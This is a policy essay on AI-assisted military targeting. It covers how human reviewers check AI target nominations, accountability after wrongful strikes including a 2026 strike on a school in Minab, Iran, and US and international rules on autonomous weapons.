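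These were off-the-shelf models, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so the rates are weak evidence of what a headquarters would get today. The experiment measured what models might recommend to a commander, but no human reviewed their choices. A follow-up would need to include commanders to measure how many of the recommendations they approve. Drinkall offers the method for testing models before deployment, which seems its best use.

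### More time and better information

People also make targeting errors without AI, and tired people make more. Stanley recalled that before Maven, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Kateryna Bondar, who studies the war in Ukraine at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Army Times that AI would reduce soldiers' mental load, since they would not have to track 600 objects on one screen by hand. Analysts relieved of that work should have more attention left for doubtful cases.

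Ignoring a machine can also be disastrous. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

AI may also show a commander civilians whom the staff would have overlooked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that suggests additional data for checks on possible collateral harm, and users can confirm or reject its suggestions. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties and has no obvious reason to overstate AI's benefits, told the magazine that AI could help armed forces improve their record.

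Whether AI gives reviewers more time depends on what the headquarters does with the hours it saves. At 55 targets a day, the 20 people in the example spend about 175 minutes on each target. Suppose that finding and describing the target takes 150 of those minutes and checking it takes 25. If AI cuts the first part to five minutes, the staff could check the same 55 targets for almost three hours each, or handle 320 targets and still check each for 25 minutes. Beyond 320 targets a day, they would have less time for each check than they had without AI, and at 1,500 they would have less than a minute and a half.

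Armies seem more likely to use the saved time to handle more targets or cut staff. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people to match work that took 2,000 in 2003. That leaves 1,980 fewer people who might notice that something is wrong. A French admiral who leads NATO's digital transformation said that the number of targets AI can nominate is "just skyrocketing", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder.

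Deaths can also rise when the error rate falls. If an unaided staff strikes 55 targets and gets 10% wrong, it makes five or six mistakes. If the same staff with AI strikes 320 and gets 3% wrong, it makes nine or ten. Supporters of AI who say each strike has become safer and critics who say more civilians die can both have a fair point. Whether the extra 265 strikes were worth it depends on their military value, which an accuracy figure does not measure.

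Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the war against Iran, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* adds that analysts and lawyers carry out their own reviews first. Several reviews catch many more errors than one if the reviewers work independently. Three people who each catch half of all errors would together let through one in eight. If all three read the same AI summary and miss the same things, they would all approve the same half of the errors.

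### Slower tempo, second sources and planted errors

A cap on tempo would directly limit reviewers' workload. Human Rights Watch wants armed forces to keep the speed and scale of AI systems within their users' cognitive capacities, and calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until such safeguards exist. It also argues that a military should not be able to use time pressure it created as an excuse. A headquarters could set its cap by dividing the reviewers' available time by the time a proper check takes, so it would need more reviewers to attack more targets.

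The usual objection is that an enemy will not respect the cap. An army could reasonably exempt attacks that cannot wait, such as those on missile launchers about to fire. An officer can also easily meet the cap without reviewing the file, by leaving it open for 25 minutes while doing something else.

A second source does more to improve the check itself. If drone footage confirmed 95% of real fighters but wrongly confirmed 20% of civilians, then among the 200 nominations with 20 errors, it would confirm 171 of the 180 fighters and four of the 20 civilians. The share of errors would fall from 10% of nominations to about 2% of confirmed targets. The army would have to investigate the other nine fighters further or leave them alone. If the second source were another program that used the same phone records, it might wrongly confirm 16 of the 20 civilians, and the share of errors would hardly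 change. The rule should therefore require a different kind of evidence, because two programs can make the same mistake.

Headquarters could also have the reviewer record a judgment of the raw evidence before seeing the machine's score, as in the West Point experiment. This takes longer and would not suit a system that searches more images than any person could look at. But it would work for the last check before a strike, and it would show how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the score.

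Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend "narrative audits", in which commanders record their reasoning, along with exercises that build the habit of challenging the machine's advice. They worry that officers who defer to AI throughout their careers will never develop judgement of their own. A written reason is useful if it mentions something the machine did not supply. If officers can paste in the system's summary, or have an AI write the reason, auditors will find full compliance without learning anything about the officers' judgement.

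Planted errors would test reviewers' judgement more directly. Airport scanners already insert fake images of weapons into pictures of real luggage to test whether screeners notice. A targeting system could likewise insert nominations that its managers know to be wrong, such as a clinic labelled as a command post. Reviewers who expect a few of these each day have a reason to keep checking, which may offset the complacency that accurate machines produce.

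An army could test its reviewers by planting false nominations, such as a clinic mislabelled as a military target, but somebody might then attack the clinic. The software would have to block every planted nomination from going further, and it would be sensible to begin with exercises. The test would also need enough planted nominations to give a reliable result. If reviewers caught 18 out of 20, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Catching 180 out of 200 would narrow the range to between 85% and 94%. The planted nominations also have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, because reviewers who spot a mislabelled clinic may still miss a phone repairman who was wrongly nominated.

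### What would settle the dispute

The simplest useful measurement is the rejection rate. If tests show that 10% of a system's nominations are wrong and reviewers reject only 1% of all nominations, they must be approving at least nine of every ten wrong ones. A high rejection rate proves less, because reviewers may be rejecting correct nominations.

A controlled trial could go further by having serving officers review old cases whose outcomes investigators have since established. One group would work without AI, one would see the AI's answer first, and one would see it only after giving their own. Each group would have 25 minutes per case, then six, then one. The researchers would count wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and vary the officers' access to a second source. If officers with AI still caught most errors at six minutes, the warnings at the September hearing would look overstated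 for that system. If their results at one minute were no better than approving everything, their approval would be a formality at that pace, and whoever chose the system and the pace would really be making the decision.

A trial cannot reproduce a real war, so armed forces would also need logs of live operations. For each nomination, the log should record when the reviewer opened it, what evidence the reviewer looked at, what the machine recommended and whether the reviewer disagreed. The Pentagon may be some way from keeping such logs. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

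## Whether anyone is held to account after a wrongful strike

A record of who approved a strike leads to accountability only if someone investigates and someone is willing to impose a penalty. The United States has published more about its mistakes than most countries that fight wars, so the best-documented cases are American. In four of them, all from before armed forces had today's AI, investigators explained fairly well what had gone wrong, but the heaviest known penalty was the loss of a command.

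### Four failures before today's AI

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the navy's investigation, compared the crew's memories with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. Crew members remembered the aircraft descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might, but the tapes showed it climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Fogarty attributed the difference to stress and found that the captain, Will Rogers, had acted reasonably on what his crew told him. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci punished nobody and set aside a recommendation to censure the officer who coordinated the ship's air defences. Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice by agreeing to pay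 $61.8 million for the Iranian dead, without admitting liability.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the two-man crew of a British Tornado in March and a US Navy pilot in April. British investigators found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, partly because its criteria for that class were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to trust the system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later recommended giving operators more control. No one is publicly known to have been punished for the three deaths.

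The attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 was the only one of the four cases that led to many penalties. An American gunship fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières trauma centre for about half an hour and killed 42 people. Its crew had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites. When they entered the coordinates of their intended target, their instruments pointed to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages. It found that people had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war but had not committed a war crime, because they did not know they were attacking a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative penalties ranging from counselling to removal from command. No prosecutor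 charged anyone, and the independent inquiry that Médecins Sans Frontières asked for never took place.

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul, a drone strike killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Analysts had followed his car for about eight hours and mistaken him for a bomber. The country's top general called the strike "righteous", and the military admitted its mistake only after *The New York Times* had reconstructed Ahmadi's day. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no breach of the law. Two senior commanders, including General Kenneth McKenzie, whose command had carried out the strike, recommended that nobody be punished, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice.

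The military could accurately describe each disaster as a chain of small errors, which made it hard to single anyone out. But it still penalised sixteen people after Kunduz, so penalising no one after Kabul was a choice. Kabul did lead to a 2022 plan under which the Pentagon hired specialists to prevent and investigate civilian harm.

### What inquiries have established about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, according to an investigation described in Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), published by Crust News, a site openly hostile to the Trump administration, gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead,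 including 120 pupils. UN investigators counted at least 178 dead in two strikes, 22 of them elsewhere, which implies the same total for the school. Other counts range from 150 to about 180.

Satellite pictures show that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military base for years. Amnesty International (2026) found that in October 2013 the school stood inside a walled compound belonging to the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By October 2016, new walls and three new gates separated it from the compound, and two guard posts had gone. A picture from December 2025 shows people in front of the school.

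In March a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, an official told NPR (OPB, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). Targeting staff had apparently relied on Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the school as part of the base. These findings came from unnamed officials, but they fit the satellite pictures.

In September a fact-finding mission of independent experts, set up by the UN Human Rights Council in 2022, found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack next door. It also found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States had acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness".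 The United States could have aimed at the building without knowing that it was a school, and the mission's case rests on the failure to check. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The White House and the State Department dismissed the report, but in the statements that the Associated Press quotes, they attacked the Human Rights Council and did not address the evidence about the building.

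A letter from 25 senators, published in July by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), lists more specific claims from press reports about the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. As early as 2019, an analyst reportedly noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but did so in a digital tool not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Staff reportedly reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. The system reportedly warned that the intelligence was old, and people ignored the warnings for "expediency". The senators qualify the claims with "if accurate", and they remain allegations until the Pentagon publishes its findings or someone tests them in public.

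### Whether AI had a part in the strike

Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources blamed people, and officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a common human error. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite pictures, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026) relays Bloomberg's report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline overstates the evidence, since AI is one of four causes the officials gave.

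The two accounts can both be true. People left a wrong entry in a database for years, and software may then have carried it into a strike plan before anyone checked it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence but reduced the opportunities to verify it. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined battlefield data, identified the unit best placed to attack each target in the Iran campaign, and proposed routes and munitions. None of this establishes what Maven did with the school. It may have nominated the building as a target, moved it up a list, or only displayed an entry that a person had made years before.

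"Overreliance" is also ambiguous. It could mean that an officer trusted a recommendation too readily, or that senior officials cut the staff who checked targets because they expected software to do the checking. The officer would be the obvious person to question in the first case, and the officials in the second.

Time pressure is not a good excuse either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but the administration had spent weeks planning the war, and the school was in a fixed location. More automation might have helped. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine.

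### Who has answered for Minab

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, promised to make the findings public. When a reporter asked Trump in June whether he would hold anyone in his administration accountable, he replied, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty," according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*.

Investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April. A US official told CNN that the later delay was needed to look further into failures that went back years. The official also said that the investigation was independent of CENTCOM and had replaced the usual final review of intelligence. But another official told CNN, as quoted by Crust News, that CENTCOM had "locked down the investigation" and stopped others from looking into the strike. The public cannot tell which official is right without the report.

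Members of Congress have pressed Pete Hegseth over the strike on a girls' school in Iran. A draft defence bill in June would have withheld three-quarters of his travel budget until he handed over the investigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026). A letter from the senators set a deadline of 20 July. In September the congressman Thomas Massie filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth that mentions the school. But on 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months.

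That was 229 days after the strike. The navy published its *Vincennes* report after 47 days, the inspector general announced his Kabul findings after 66, and the far longer Kunduz report took 209. By mid-October, no penalty for the Minab strike had become public, and the administration had not formally accepted responsibility.

Other strikes may never get this much attention. Cooper told senators in May that CENTCOM had used 13,629 munitions and had one active investigation into civilian casualties. The Intercept (2026) reports that the command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. If only one munition in a hundred had harmed a civilian, the remaining team member would have about 136 cases.

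Courts outside the United States offer little recourse. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so its prosecutor could act only if Iran accepted the court's jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case. The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap* argues that no legal mechanism lets the victims' families compel disclosure of the targeting data, the AI's recommendations or the chain of authorisation. This slightly overstates the problem, because American law lets anyone sue for government records, and *The New York Times* obtained parts of the Kabul investigation that way. But the law exempts properly classified material, which could cover most of what the families want to know.

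### The records an investigator needs

An investigator needs six records to find out what AI contributed to a strike. Each would resolve a question that is still open about Minab.

| Record | What it would show about Minab |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the software in use on 28 February was the version that testers had approved |
| Input data | Which database entry and satellite pictures the system used, and how old they were |
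| Recommendation | Whether the system proposed the school, ranked it or only passed on a person's entry |
| Time spent on review | Whether anyone opened the file for long enough to look at a recent picture |
| Approver | Who accepted the target, and who dismissed any warning |
| Delegated authority | Who allowed that person to approve it, and on what conditions |

The model version and the input data are the most valuable, because investigators could run the same version on the same data and see whether it proposed the school again. If it did, they could correct only the old database entry and run the system once more. If the school then disappeared from the list, the entry was the main cause, and if it stayed, the model had a fault as well. Some models vary their answers, so each test might need a hundred runs. Investigators could also give the old file to analysts who had no AI. If most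 of them approved the target too, AI probably made little difference to the judgement, though it might still have shortened the time for making it.

This works only if someone saved the data as it was on the day of the strike. Staff tend to correct the database afterward, which is sensible but destroys the evidence unless they keep a copy of the old version.

In February 2024, CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped identify targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Airwars calls this the first such American statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later said it could not determine whether AI was used in Iraq that year. If both statements were honest, the military knew it had used AI in the operation but could not trace that use to a particular target.

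### Recorded delegations

Blycha and colleagues propose the legal registry as part of a design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would create several of these records automatically. The registry would cover AI systems and data sets. Each would have a digital instrument attached, which could apply the legislation and court decisions in force when the AI acts, as well as the limits of the delegated authority.

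Under AULA, the DIA's target database would have had a named owner. Its instrument might have required a new satellite image before anyone used an entry more than a year old. At Minab, staff could reportedly ignore a warning about old data. AULA's software would have blocked the target or referred it to a named commander, and an investigator could have seen at once who approved it.

The design would have helped less with the analyst's 2019 note, because the software could have used the note only if someone had connected the tool that held it. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework and defence use itself among the design's limits. A commander under pressure might also approve two hundred exceptions in an afternoon. The log would then be useful as proof that the commander had approved them, but it would not have prevented the children's deaths.

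Blycha and colleagues want the registry to be independent of the organisations that deploy AI. For a military, this independence is probably the most important part of the proposal and the hardest to achieve. A command that controls its own log can delete an entry or let it expire, but the entry would be much harder to lose if an inspector general or a court held a copy.

### Telling the legislature within 72 hours

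Malik and colleagues propose a duty to inform a legislature, before anything has gone wrong, about autonomous cyber weapons that can attack without human approval of each engagement and might damage civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon, the government would have to notify a legislative committee with access to classified information, such as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee. The notice would confirm that officials had identified the responsible unit and commander and assessed proportionality, and would describe the targets and foreseeable harm to others. It would leave out the underlying classified evidence, and the committee could publish a redacted summary.

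A ministry could satisfy such a duty with a form letter, so the committee would also have the power to question the weapon's reviewers in closed session. Malik and colleagues reason that a false document is easy to write, but several people will struggle to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning. They admit that they know of no direct test of this. They also cite research suggesting that legislators prefer to wait for someone to raise an alarm, because regular inspection takes up their time.

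Malik and colleagues examined six oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these committees access to secret material often bar them from reviewing specific ongoing operations. Most countries would therefore have to change the law before their committees could receive one.

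As written, the duty would not have covered the Minab strike, because people approved the targets that Maven processed. Extending it to every AI-assisted strike would be impractical, since a committee cannot read a thousand notices in a day. One notice for the use of a targeting system in a campaign would be more workable. It could state which kinds of target the system may propose, how old its data may be and how long a person must spend on each check. Planning for the war took weeks, so a committee with such a notice might have asked about the age of the target data before the strikes began. It might equally have asked nothing, and its members would then have found it awkward to criticise the strike later.

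### Secrecy, trade secrets and self-protection

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of these records secret. A list of who holds delegated authority would show an enemy whom to kill or deceive, and the input data could reveal where satellites are pointed and whose phones the military has tapped. These risks justify restricting access to the records, but not failing to keep them. The Kunduz report shows that a military can publish thousands of pages about a strike, with names and methods removed, while the war continues.

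Suppliers' trade secrets are easier to deal with. Investigators have to run the model to reproduce a recommendation, but they don't need to copy it or learn how the company trained it. A contract could require the supplier to preserve every version that a military has used and to let investigators with security clearance run those versions on government computers. If a rerun revealed a fault, investigators might need the training data to explain it, and the company would have a legitimate reason to keep that data secret. A judge or an expert with security clearance could then examine the data privately, as courts already arrange in commercial disputes.

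The military's interest in protecting its own people is the most serious difficulty, because it affects the officials who decide what becomes public and who is punished. According to the senators' letter, Cooper ordered the investigation of the Minab strike, which his command had carried out. Even if the investigators were as independent as the official told CNN, they submitted their findings to CENTCOM, and the Pentagon's leaders then decided when anyone else would see them. Better logs would not change that, but a fixed deadline for publishing a redacted report might, as might a rule barring anyone whose command carried out a strike from recommending the penalties for it.

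The armed forces can reasonably argue against taking accountability too far, because investigators often learn most from people who do not fear punishment. Air-safety investigators usually work separately from prosecutors for this reason. The military could do the same, with one inquiry that protects honest witnesses in order to find the fault and another, outside the command, that decides on penalties. The need for candour would hardly justify keeping both sets of findings secret.

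### Does AI make accountability harder?

AI, like older machines, can leave better evidence than people do. The *Vincennes* tapes showed that the crew had sincerely misremembered events. Some of the most damaging allegations about Minab, those about the 2019 note and the ignored warnings, also concern entries in digital systems, which investigators can check more directly than an officer's memory of a conversation.

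However, the evidence from the *Vincennes* did not lead to a penalty, and the evidence about Minab had not led to one by mid-October. This suggests that a lack of evidence is often a smaller obstacle to accountability than the reluctance of the people in charge to act on the evidence they have. AI probably makes it easier for them not to act, because it lets a force attack far more targets than its investigators can examine.

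A fair test would compare strikes by the same military with and without AI. An outside auditor could draw 200 of each at random, ask the command for the relevant records, and count how many it produced within a month. The auditor could then look for civilian deaths that the command had missed, and follow each confirmed case to see whether an inquiry identified the decision that caused it and whether anyone above the operator faced a consequence. If the AI-assisted strikes had fuller records and the inquiries into them led to more findings and penalties, the optimists would be right that AI can improve accountability. Fuller records with no more penalties would suggest that the problem lies with the people who read them. If the records were worse, AI would be making accountability harder, and armies would have to fix their logging before other reforms could help much.

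## Whether "any lawful use" is a sufficient limit

An inquiry into a wrongful strike can fault people only for breaking a rule. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause permits any use of AI that the law doesn't forbid. But the law of war has no rules specific to AI, and most of the American rules that mention it are policies that the Pentagon writes for itself and can change.

### How firmly each limit binds

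The table runs from the limits on American forces that are hardest to change to the easiest.

| Limit | What it requires | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Customary law of war | Attackers must distinguish civilians, keep harm proportionate and take precautions | No state alone, since it shifts over years with the practice of many |
| Geneva Conventions of 1949 | Humane treatment of the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands | A state can leave on a year's notice, but not during a war it is fighting |
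| Statute | The War Crimes Act of 1996 makes grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions a federal crime | Congress, which narrowed the act in 2006 |
| Executive policy | Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, and senior review of some weapons | The Pentagon's leaders, with a signature |

The rule that covers autonomous weapons most fully is therefore the easiest to change. Congress could fill the gap by statute but so far has barely done so. The defence act for 2026 provides for a committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI, and a common framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, lists both among the act's most notable AI provisions. Both require the Pentagon to make rules, but neither limits what AI may do in an attack.

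American policy on anti-personnel mines shows how fast a rule of this kind can change. President Obama restricted their use in 2014, President Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. States can also leave treaties. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all gave notice of withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention, but their parliaments voted in public and the treaty required six months' notice.

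A strike can also break a directive and still be lawful. The officer responsible might face discipline, but a contract for "any lawful use" would probably cover his use of the AI.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central rule of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", with good reason, because a single fixed rule would suit some weapons badly. A ship's gun has seconds to stop an incoming missile, so its crew can exercise judgment only when they switch it on, while a drone that hunts people in a town might need someone to approve every target. But without a fixed rule, the directive sets no minimum level of human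 judgment.

The review procedure is more definite. Suppose the army wants a drone that patrols a stretch of road and attacks any enemy tank it finds. Under the directive, this drone counts as autonomous because the operator has chosen a type of target rather than a particular tank or formation.

1. Before formal development, three officials must approve the project: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the drone will keep to the time and area its commander intends, and that it accounts for the risk to things that are not targets.
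2. Testers try the drone in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts to it.
3. Before the army fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They look for a completed legal review, trained operators, monitoring for changed conditions, and proof that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves.
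4. If the army later wants to use the drone in a city, or against lorries, and the change goes well beyond what the officials approved, the process starts again.

These are real checks, and the fourth would have caught the algorithm in Filler's example, which engineers trained in cities and commanders then used in the countryside. The exemptions are mostly sensible. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack need no senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. But the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, which is a large exception when the department is at war.

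Outsiders cannot tell how often any of this happens. DefenseScoop (2023) asked for months how the new reviews were going, but the Pentagon said little.

The directive's scope is a bigger weakness than its exemptions, because it excludes cyber operations and systems that are not weapons. Maven needs no review under the directive if it recommends the same tanks as targets to an officer, even though American forces used it extensively in Iran. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the software linking detection to attack should itself count as a weapon system. That change would matter more than any tighter rules for drones.

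Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous also depends on how the military intends to use it. A drone that could choose its own targets is semi-autonomous, and exempt from senior review, if the military intends operators always to choose its targets. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

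Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's work on updating the directive in 2022, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that no such requirement exists. The text supports this, because officials can use the directive's review procedure to approve weapons that act without a human operator in the loop. The official may have been describing what American forces do in practice, but the forces could change that practice without amending the directive.

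### The order to rewrite it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version or deadline, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force. The lack of public information is weak evidence, though, because the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine with a larger role for AI in April and the public learned of it in June, from internal documents seen by Bloomberg, as Amoussou (2026) recounts in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*.

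The memorandum says the updated directive should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but it does not repeat the standard of human judgment. It defines a chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". A force could meet that definition by having every order properly signed, even if nobody in the chain judged any particular target. The memorandum holds commanders accountable, but in a passage about censorship, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties rather than decisions about whom to kill.

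The new memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the new text of paying "lip service" to rights. Horowitz is less alarmed. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons and that an annual review could tighten the rules as well as loosen them. But he thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

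### Human responsibility in the defence bill

Several members of Congress tried to limit military AI by law in 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban three military uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Just Security reports that by June, five senators had introduced bills on military AI, hoping to influence the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year.

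The Senate Armed Services Committee put a version into its draft defense bill that month. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, attribute it to an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says most of the wording came from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts from another that Kelly wrote with a House colleague. The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the draft to the full Senate. Kelly voted against it, objecting to its cost and to the war with Iran.

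The draft would turn the directive's standard and review procedure into statute. It would also require that people be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A repository would collect records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These provisions would give investigators some of the kinds of records they needed after Minab. The draft would also bar AI, without exception, from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

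On conventional weapons, the draft is more permissive than its supporters' language suggests. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and NOTUS notes that it does not spell out what human judgment involves. Its main phrase is "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had called for a stronger standard, under which service members would hold "final decision-making authority" over lethal autonomous weapons. A general can be ultimately responsible for a swarm that picks its own targets, even though he does not make the final decision about any of them.

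The draft also relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which would have to confirm that weapons work as expected against a real opponent. The administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

Kelly's amendment would only partly override Trump's order to rewrite the directive, though O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that it would effectively override the order. A defense secretary could no longer delete the requirement of human judgment, but he would still decide how much judgment was appropriate. Few people could sue if he decided badly, because American courts rarely hear challenges to how the military fights. Congress would have to enforce the law itself, through hearings and budgets.

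Representative Valerie Foushee's amendment, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), asks for a review of the risks from AI that can select, engage or only recommend targets without appropriate human judgment. The review would not have banned anything, but it would have covered systems like Maven because it included AI that recommends targets.

Campaigners were still pressing for safeguards in October, when the Center for American Progress published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The latest text is the 8 December print of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually means that negotiators from both chambers have agreed on the wording. The sections on procurement and research include standards for autonomous defences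 against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, but none of their headings mentions human judgment or responsibility. The Senate's rules could still appear in a later part of the bill, so this evidence doesn't show whether they were dropped or kept.

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to speed up the use of drones across the armed forces, and the Pentagon is not waiting for Congress to authorise it. A new combatant command needs a statute, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to a memo of 30 November, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without one. The existing directive would bind the new command unless someone changed it.

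### A night in Geneva

A majority of states at the November 2026 review conference in Geneva wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. One group of states wanted more than the American standard of appropriate judgment. The Cove notes that 42 states, not including Australia, had called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

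In Løvold's account, most states initially backed talks on a binding protocol by 2028 early in the week. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which already left its legal force undecided. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the proposal no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions".

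Russia did more of the blocking than the United States. It had held up the agenda on the opening day, and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, in Løvold's account, had helped Russia weaken the text, but he records no American objection to the two o'clock version. Russia refused that version first, so the United States never had to show whether it would have accepted it.

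The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide after that whether it will be binding. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty would have stronger rules, but Russia and the United States probably would not join.

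### What Trump and Xi were said to have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI that month, in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks contained that agreement. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, notes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details and that China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

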